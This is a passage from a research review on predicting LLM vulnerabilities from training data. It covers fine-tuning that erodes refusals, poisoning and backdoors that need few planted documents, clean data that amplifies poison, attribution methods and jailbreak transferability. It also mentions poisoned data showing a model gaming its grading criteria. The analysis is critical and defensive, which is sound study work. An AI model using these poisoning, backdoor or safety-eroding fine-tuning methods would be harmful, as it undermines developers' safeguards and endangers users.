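Pandey and colleagues also looked for properties of the datasets that might explain the ASRs. They computed 13 features, including the length, toxicity and sentiment of the text, and compared how the datasets ranked on each feature with how they ranked by ASR. The strongest correlations were 0.71 for answer length and −0.71 for the answers' *type-token ratio*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The correlations for prompt and answer toxicity were 0.71 and 0.70.

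The reported p-value for the strongest correlations is about 0.0009, which matches a sample of 18 (six datasets times three attacks). But the three attacks on a model share the same training data, so they are not three independent tests of a dataset feature. With a sample of six, the p-value is about 0.11, and one or two of 13 unrelated features would reach that level by chance. Several of the features also measure nearly the same thing. For example, longer texts repeat more words, so their type-token ratio is lower.

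The next step was a *mediation analysis*, which divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

Pandey and colleagues tested whether dataset features affect the embedding attack's success rate (ASR) through how far the model's activations move between training checkpoints. For prompt toxicity, the indirect effect, which runs through this movement, was 0.82 out of a total of 0.88. They take this to mean that toxic prompts weaken the model by shifting its activations. For answer toxicity, they report a direct effect of 0.84, but its p-value is 0.59, so the data do not establish it.

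A mediation analysis can support a causal claim only if nothing else explains the relationship. Here the two harmful datasets combined toxic prompts, toxic answers and examples of compliance with harmful requests. Their average prompt toxicity was about 0.03, compared with below 0.002 in the general, legal and engineering sets. Six datasets aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered. Researchers would need datasets that differ in one feature at a time, such as one that pairs toxic prompts with refusals.

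### Similarity to the safety data

Fine-tuning might do more damage when the new data resembles the data used to train the model to refuse. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) tests this by controlling both the safety training and the later fine-tuning. The researchers trained the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B on ordinary conversations and refusals of harmful requests. They chose subsets from a pool of 7,774 safety examples, based on similarity to the later fine-tuning data.

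Their measure is the cosine similarity between two lists of activations, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The activations come from the last token of each example, in a model without safety training. After the later fine-tuning, the researchers sent plain harmful requests and measured the share of unsafe answers. The table shows the results for subsets of 5,000 safety examples and for the full set.

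| Later fine-tuning data | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 100 harmless requests for lists | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| 100 harmful answers | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Summaries of conversations (SAMSum) | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |

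*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* describes the advantage of dissimilar safety data as consistent, but the results for harmful answers are an exception. Across two model sizes, two subset sizes and four kinds of later data, the least similar subset did better in 15 of 16 comparisons without an extra defence, and the average difference was about five points. Many of the individual differences could be chance, but the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

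The full safety set nearly always did better than any subset, so this result does not justify discarding similar safety examples. The researchers suggest that a fine-tuning service could instead compare a customer's data with the safety data behind several models and pick the model whose safety data is least similar. But publishing safety data could help an attacker build a fine-tuning set that resembles it.

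Similarity among the fine-tuning examples also affected safety. The researchers grouped the examples in Alpaca by their activations and took 100 from a group of requests for lists. Fine-tuning the released Llama-2-7B chat model on these raised its share of unsafe answers from 0% to 56.3%. A hundred examples that an earlier method selected for resembling harmful data raised it to 40.7%.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

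A toxicity filter would pass most of these examples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, instead look for examples that push the model towards compliance. They found that a model fine-tuned on harmless data still represented harmful and harmless requests differently, but its activations had shifted in a direction associated with complying. To find this direction, v, they averaged the model's activations over harmful answers and over refusals, and took the difference. Each training example then gets the score

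score = (h_training − h_own) · v

where h_training is the average activation over the answer in the dataset and h_own is the average over the answer that the model would have given itself. To save computation, they approximate h_own by the activation at the end of the prompt.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples at a time. Before fine-tuning, the model had an attack success rate of 12.8% on DirectHarm4, a set of plain harmful requests.

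| Source of the 1,000 examples | Random | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 36.8% | 63.8% | 1.5% |
| Dolly, another set of general instructions | 37.0% | 91.0% | 2.0% |

The score therefore predicts damage well at the extremes, and does so before any fine-tuning. The low rates in the last column may come with more refusals of harmless requests, which the ASR does not measure. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to be the most damaging, which agrees with the correlation Pandey and colleagues found for answer length.

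Filtering was less effective than one might expect from the table. Zhang and colleagues removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores from a random set of 10,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose ASR started at 11%, this reduced the ASR from 61.8% to 32.5% with Alpaca and from 80.5% to 47.0% with Dolly. About half of the increase remained, so it must have come from examples that looked less risky individually.

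### Harmful training spreads between subjects

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found that fine-tuning a model to comply with one category of harmful requests also weakens it in many others, so a list of the subjects in the training data would miss many of its new weaknesses. They used reinforcement learning to make two open models comply with harmful requests from a single category, such as deception or violence, and repeated this for six categories. Across 16 test categories, the average harmfulness score was about 4.6 out of 5, and the models resisted requests from categories outside their training only slightly better. The main exception was the privacy-trained model.

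When forecasting behaviour by domain, whether the data contains harmful examples may therefore matter more than their subject. The result fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that compliance is a general tendency, unlike knowledge of particular facts. However, Kabir and Tiganj tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and did not repeat the training with different random seeds. Scores so close to the maximum could also hide differences between categories.

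Compliance can spread to subjects on which the model has little knowledge. When Kabir and Tiganj trained models on a mixture of categories, 18% to 25% of the compliant answers failed a check for valid content. Pandey and colleagues' results also suggest that a lack of knowledge limits the damage. Their second harmful dataset raised the average ASR from 2% to 71% for crime but only from 13% to 21% for copyright. Most of the copyright requests asked for song lyrics or passages from books, which even a model that complies can supply only if it has memorised them.

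### Backdoors and the number of planted examples

The datasets described so far changed a model's behaviour across many requests. An attacker who can add text to the training data (*data poisoning*) may prefer to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The elicitation probability can be near zero for every ordinary input and near one for inputs with the trigger. Random testing will almost certainly miss even a three-token trigger, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible triggers of that length.

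*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. Each model was pretrained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the 250 documents made up a smaller share of the larger models' training data. Researchers used to describe the amount of planted data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models were safer because an attacker would have to plant more documents.

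Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell by a factor of about 22, but the attack worked equally well. A limit of 0.001% would have protected the smallest model but allowed about 1,500 planted documents in the largest model's data, six times as many as the attack needed.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for hidden actions by AI agents. In 161 fine-tuning runs, no run produced a working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up about half of the data.

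The number of planted documents needed therefore depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survived safety training. In a separate test, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a more complex planted behaviour could survive later training on clean data, but 2,500 planted documents produced it on only 1.4% of test prompts.

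### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding clean examples to a poisoned dataset can make the poison take effect rather than dilute it. In the main demonstration, a version of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Clarke and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

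Training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so extra training steps did not explain the result. Clarke and colleagues also kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was zero when all or none of the examples were poisoned, and peaked at 59% when 30% were.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave the cause of the trait unclear. The number task and the name Michael always appear together, and training tends to link the trait to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, so the name becomes the better explanation. They express this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

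L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76.

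The formula could also explain why clean data made so little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Once there are many similar clean examples, the last term is close to zero, and the strength depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. But the formula is only a rough guide. It predicts almost no effect without clean data, yet another small model, Gemma-3-4B, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

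The kind of clean data also mattered. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the model gave no German answers. In a test with a harmful trait, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that asked it to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the data was clean answers to similar tasks, the rate under that prompt rose to 15.7%, but the rate stayed low under an ordinary system prompt. A developer who tested the poisoned examples on their own could have approved them. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in much larger models.

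### Why proportions are not enough

A dataset's proportions alone do not determine how it affects a model's worst-case behaviour. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, random samples of 1,000 and 10,000 Dolly examples had roughly the same composition, but they gave Llama-3.1-8B attack success rates of 21.5% and 80.5% respectively. The larger Alpaca sample did less damage to Llama-3-8B than the smaller one, so more data is not always worse. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, very different proportions had the same effect.

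A useful description of the fine-tuning data would also give the number of examples of each kind, how closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones, and how the whole set relates to the model's earlier safety training. Even with these details, a developer would need to test the complete mixture, because its parts can interact. The average over the mixture matters very little for a backdoor, because a few hundred documents, whose share of the data would round to 0.00%, can determine the model's worst answer.

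## Predicting a model's weaknesses without attacking it

To predict how a model will respond to attacks without running any, a forecaster can examine its training data, alone or together with a model, or compare the model with others that people have already attacked. Forecasters have learned little from the data alone so far. Pandey and colleagues found correlations between dataset features and attack success rates (ASRs), but across only six datasets, and some data changes a model's behaviour without containing anything suspicious.

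In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love pandas and had it write lists of numbers. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on these lists raised the share of answers naming the panda as its favourite animal from 13% to 30%. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything wrong with the data, although GPT-4o's instructions explained that such data can carry hidden preferences.

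### Simulating the effect of fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues' own method uses the data together with the model that a developer plans to fine-tune:

1. The model reads every training example, and the researchers record its activations at the last token, in every layer.
2. They average these activations over the examples, which gives one vector h per layer.
3. While the model answers test questions, they add a multiple of h to its activations a, so that a becomes a + α × h.
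4. The share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour is the forecast.

Wang and colleagues hope that h contains weak traces of everything the data would teach, and that adding it to the activations makes these traces visible. Too large an α makes the model write nonsense, so they try values from 0 to 8 and keep the highest rate at which the answers are still coherent. The method took at most about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

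| Fine-tuning data for Qwen3-14B | Behaviour | Before | After | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference for pandas | Names the panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Hidden preference for the UK | Names the UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Hidden preference for Ronald Reagan | Names Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| Hidden preference for New York City | Names New York | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
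| Instructions, some on safety | Unsafe answer | 40.8% | 41.9% | 47.3% |
| Instructions, none on safety | Unsafe answer | 40.8% | 44.9% | 52.1% |
| Secure program code | Unsafe answer | 40.8% | 47.9% | 45.1% |
| Insecure program code | Unsafe answer | 40.8% | 45.4% | 44.9% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The Reagan forecast gets the direction right but misses most of the change, and the New York forecast gets the direction wrong. The selection rule makes it almost impossible to predict a fall in the rate, because it picks the highest rate in a range that includes the starting rate (α = 0, which leaves the model unchanged).

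Only the last four rows concern adversarial inputs. Wang and colleagues measured unsafe answers with 200 attack prompts from an existing collection, without adapting them to the fine-tuned models. The four forecasts are off by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points for assuming that fine-tuning changes nothing. They also rank both instruction sets as more damaging than both code sets, when the opposite was true.

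Zhang and colleagues' DataShield score, which also uses activations recorded before fine-tuning, separated very damaging examples from harmless ones much more clearly, but they tested it with plain harmful requests.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

*Influence functions* apply after training. They estimate how a behaviour f would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

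I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the trained weights and L for the loss on an example. The gradient ∇L describes how training on the example would move the weights, and ∇f describes how the behaviour changes when the weights move. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Removing one of N examples should change f by about −I(z)/N.

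Suppose a model has one weight, and training sets it to the average of ten numbers. If the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14, the formula predicts that removing the 14 will lower the weight by 0.9, while the actual drop is 1.0. For a language model, H is too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. The behaviour also has to be a smooth function of the weights, so they replace the judge's verdict with something like the log-probability of a typical refusal.

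Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared influence estimates with the results of actual retraining. They mainly studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. For four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they deleted the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest or lowest estimated influence, or doubled their weight, and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were no more reliable than those of changing random examples, and some went in the wrong direction.

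They repeated the experiment with safety refusals on OLMo2-7B. The table shows safety scores (higher is safer) on three sets of harmful prompts, two of which, WildJailbreak and DAN, consist of jailbreaks.

| Change to the fine-tuning data | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 69.3% | 84.1% |
| Delete examples estimated to strengthen refusal | 78.4% | 66.7% | 82.5% |
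| Delete examples estimated to weaken refusal | 78.4% | 67.7% | 82.5% |
| Delete random examples | 76.3% | 64.3% | 80.6% |
| Make the "strengthening" examples comply | 33.4% | 56.7% | 41.6% |
| Make random examples comply | 34.6% | 52.0% | 63.1% |

All three kinds of deletion lowered the scores slightly, and random deletion lowered them most, though differences this small may be noise. If the estimates were accurate, deleting the examples that weaken refusal would have made the model safer. Rewriting the answers in the same examples had a large effect. Choosing the examples by influence made that effect much larger on HarmBench, but not on the two jailbreak sets.

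Results for backdoors are better, though not with influence functions, the classic method. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted backdoor examples in the fine-tuning data of three open models and checked whether attribution methods ranked them highest. About 1% to 5% of the ten highest-ranked examples were planted when they used influence functions, and all were when they used their own method. Their method compares the model's activations and the gradients of those activations on the failing prompt with those on each training example. It looks for examples that resemble the failure and does not estimate the effect of removing them.

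Resemblance is a good guide when every example with the trigger is poisoned. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added decoys, which were examples with correct answers that contained the trigger in other contexts. Ranking examples by the similarity of their activations then selected decoys about twice as often as random choice did. TracIn, a gradient method, did much better, but only with a suitable measure of the behaviour. Of its top-ranked examples (the top 5% of the data), 57% were poisoned when it tracked the loss on the whole response, compared with 95% when it tracked the model's score for the planted wrong answer. Retraining without the top 10% cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

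So removing training examples had the expected effect for a backdoor but not for refusal. A likely reason is that a backdoor depends on a few examples that nothing else in the data can replace, while many examples can teach a model to refuse. In both cases, the researchers already knew which behaviour to trace. An evaluator who has not discovered a backdoor's trigger cannot trace the response to the examples that caused it, so attribution explains known failures better than it predicts new ones.

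### Comparing a model with others

A forecaster can also ignore the training data and ask which tested models a new one resembles. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 82 models from 24 providers. They send the same m prompts, or probes, to every model and convert each answer into a vector, so that similar answers have similar vectors. The distance between models i and j is

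D = √[(1/m) × Σₖ |μᵢₖ − μⱼₖ|²]

where μᵢₖ is model i's average answer vector for probe k. They place the models on an eight-dimensional map that preserves these distances as well as possible, learn how the ASR varies across the map, and read off a forecast for the new model.

Their test used 79 of the models, randomly split 200 times into 50 for learning and 29 for testing. The task was to pick out the quarter of models most susceptible to 2,622 fixed prompts. They scored the forecasts by average precision, where random guessing gives about 0.25 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 50 probes, the map alone scored 0.87, and adding the share of probes that succeeded raised this to 0.94.

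Most of the information in the combined forecast came from direct testing. With 50 probes, the share of successful probes had a weight of 84%, and adding the map reduced the average error by only 0.3 percentage points. With five probes, the map reduced the error by about five points. The map should help more when there are fewer probes, because the standard error for an ASR near 50% is 22 points with five probes and 7 points with 50.

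Most of the probes were attack prompts. But probes from the harmless category predicted ASRs about as well as those from a typical harmful category, so it may be possible to predict a model's ASR without attacking it. Helm and colleagues take this as a sign that the map captures a model's general behaviour, not its weakness on a particular subject. Their main judge counted almost any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so the map may mostly reflect how readily a model refuses. Every model also received the same prompts, so the results do not show whether the map can predict how well an adaptive attack would work.

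The method uses no training data, and one experiment shows a limit on what training data could predict. Helm and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B with 100 different system prompts. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, although the weights and training data stayed the same. Anyone predicting this rate from training data would also need to know how the developer will deploy the model.

### Which jailbreaks carry over to another model

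Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, asked whether a jailbreak's success on one model predicts its success on another. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models, and sampled ten answers to each. A judge scored each answer out of 1. A jailbreak's *strength* on the first model is its average score, and it succeeds on the second model if the best of its ten answers scores at least 0.5.

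They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then divided the number of prompts on both lists by the number of different prompts across the two lists. If 50 prompts are on both lists, there are 150 different prompts in total and the similarity is 0.33.

An attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another better when the two models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models had poor transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these and three were closely related Llama models, so it is hard to separate the effect of similarity from that of model family in this group.

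Angell and colleagues found stronger evidence by training one model to imitate another model (the target) on harmless instructions. They included some of the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safety training, and did not need any of the target's answers to harmful requests. In one pair, this raised the similarity of the models' activations from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then transferred better to the target, including suffixes from a new gradient search. However, imitation may change more than the similarity of activations.

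Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training. Similar training data might produce similar representations, but the researchers did not compare the models' training data. The method can help forecasters decide which known jailbreaks to worry about, but it can't reveal a weakness that nobody has found in any related model.

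### Memorised text as a comparison

Training data is a much better guide to whether a model will reproduce a passage it was trained on. *Extraction* means getting a model to output such a passage, which may contain private details or copyrighted text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied three models whose training data is public. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of training documents and searched the full training sets for the continuations. In this attack, 0.14% to 0.52% of the outputs were at least 50 tokens long and occurred in full in a training document. The figure was at most 0.03% when the prompt was an ordinary sentence from outside the training data. In three of the four combinations of model and training set, models given no prompt or a single common word reproduced about as much training text as under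 the attack, or more. Most of that text was duplicated licences, code and templates.

Earlier work cited in *Merlin* (2026) found that memorisation grows with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. But a model reproduces a passage exactly only if it gets every token right. If it gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce the whole passage about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 61% at a probability of 0.99. Gradual gains in per-token probability can therefore have little effect on exact reproduction at first and a large effect later. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that 3-billion-parameter models memorised text only after many repetitions.

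A count of copies should include near-copies, which contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact ones, according to another study that *Merlin* cites. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a tenfold drop in memorised output after researchers removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the training data. In the *Hubble* (2025) experiment, researchers inserted chosen passages into the data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The models memorised a passage less when the training set was larger, an effect called dilution. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, however, the success of a backdoor depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the data.

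The amount of text an attacker obtains still depends on the attack. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) extracted training text from Llama 3 70B Instruct with up to 18.8% of their prompts, after fine-tuning that weakened its safety training. An earlier fine-tuning attack succeeded with 2.8%. A model may also have memorised a passage that an attack fails to extract, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out, citing estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The number of copies of a passage in the training data is therefore a better guide to whether that passage is at risk than to how many passages an attacker will extract.

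Compliance with harmful requests is harder to predict than reproduction of training passages. A program can check whether an output matches a passage, but deciding whether an output is harmful requires a judge. Because a passage is a single text, an evaluator can also count its copies and calculate its probability token by token. Many different answers to a harmful request would satisfy an attacker, and there is no set of documents whose copies an evaluator could count. Models can also learn to comply from harmless examples, as the fine-tuning experiments showed. Knowledge of a rare technical fact is probably between the two in difficulty, because the fact has identifiable sources but many possible wordings.

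### What a fair test requires

In a fair test of any of these methods, the forecaster fixes any adjustable settings, such as α in Wang and colleagues' method, and commits to a figure for each model or domain before anyone attacks it.

The forecaster should be tested on unseen datasets and models. In Helm and colleagues' random splits, models from the same provider could appear in both the learning and the test group. Holding out whole providers, or forecasting newer models from older ones, would be a harder test. The test also needs enough cases, because a random ranking of four datasets has a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of being completely right.

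People who have not seen the forecasts should then attack every model with the same amount of computation, adapting the attack to each one. If they knew the forecasts, they might try harder on the models they expected to be weak. If they used a fixed set of prompts instead of adapting the attack, the test would show only whether the forecaster can predict resistance to those prompts.

Finally, the forecast has to do better than a simple baseline that uses only a model's size and its refusal rate r on plain harmful requests. An evaluator could fit such a baseline to earlier models:

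ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(size) + b₂ × r

and score the forecast by

skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast) / (average error of the baseline)

A skill of 1 means the forecast is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than the baseline. A forecast may be able to beat a baseline based on refusal of plain requests, because such refusal only weakly predicted which subjects were most vulnerable in the MLCommons benchmark. The finished model's refusal rate cannot be measured before fine-tuning, so the fairest simple baseline for a forecast made at that stage is the original model's ASR. Wang and colleagues' four safety forecasts have a skill of about 0.06 against that baseline.

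A test like this is practical for fine-tuning data. A research group could fine-tune a small model separately on each of 30 datasets, use half of the results to develop a method, and forecast the other half. Attacking all 30 models on 200 requests each, with 500 steps per request, would take roughly 4,500 to 15,000 hours on one graphics processor at the speed of Ehghaghi and colleagues' gradient attack. The same test for pretraining data would take far more computation, because the group would have to train a model from scratch on every mixture.
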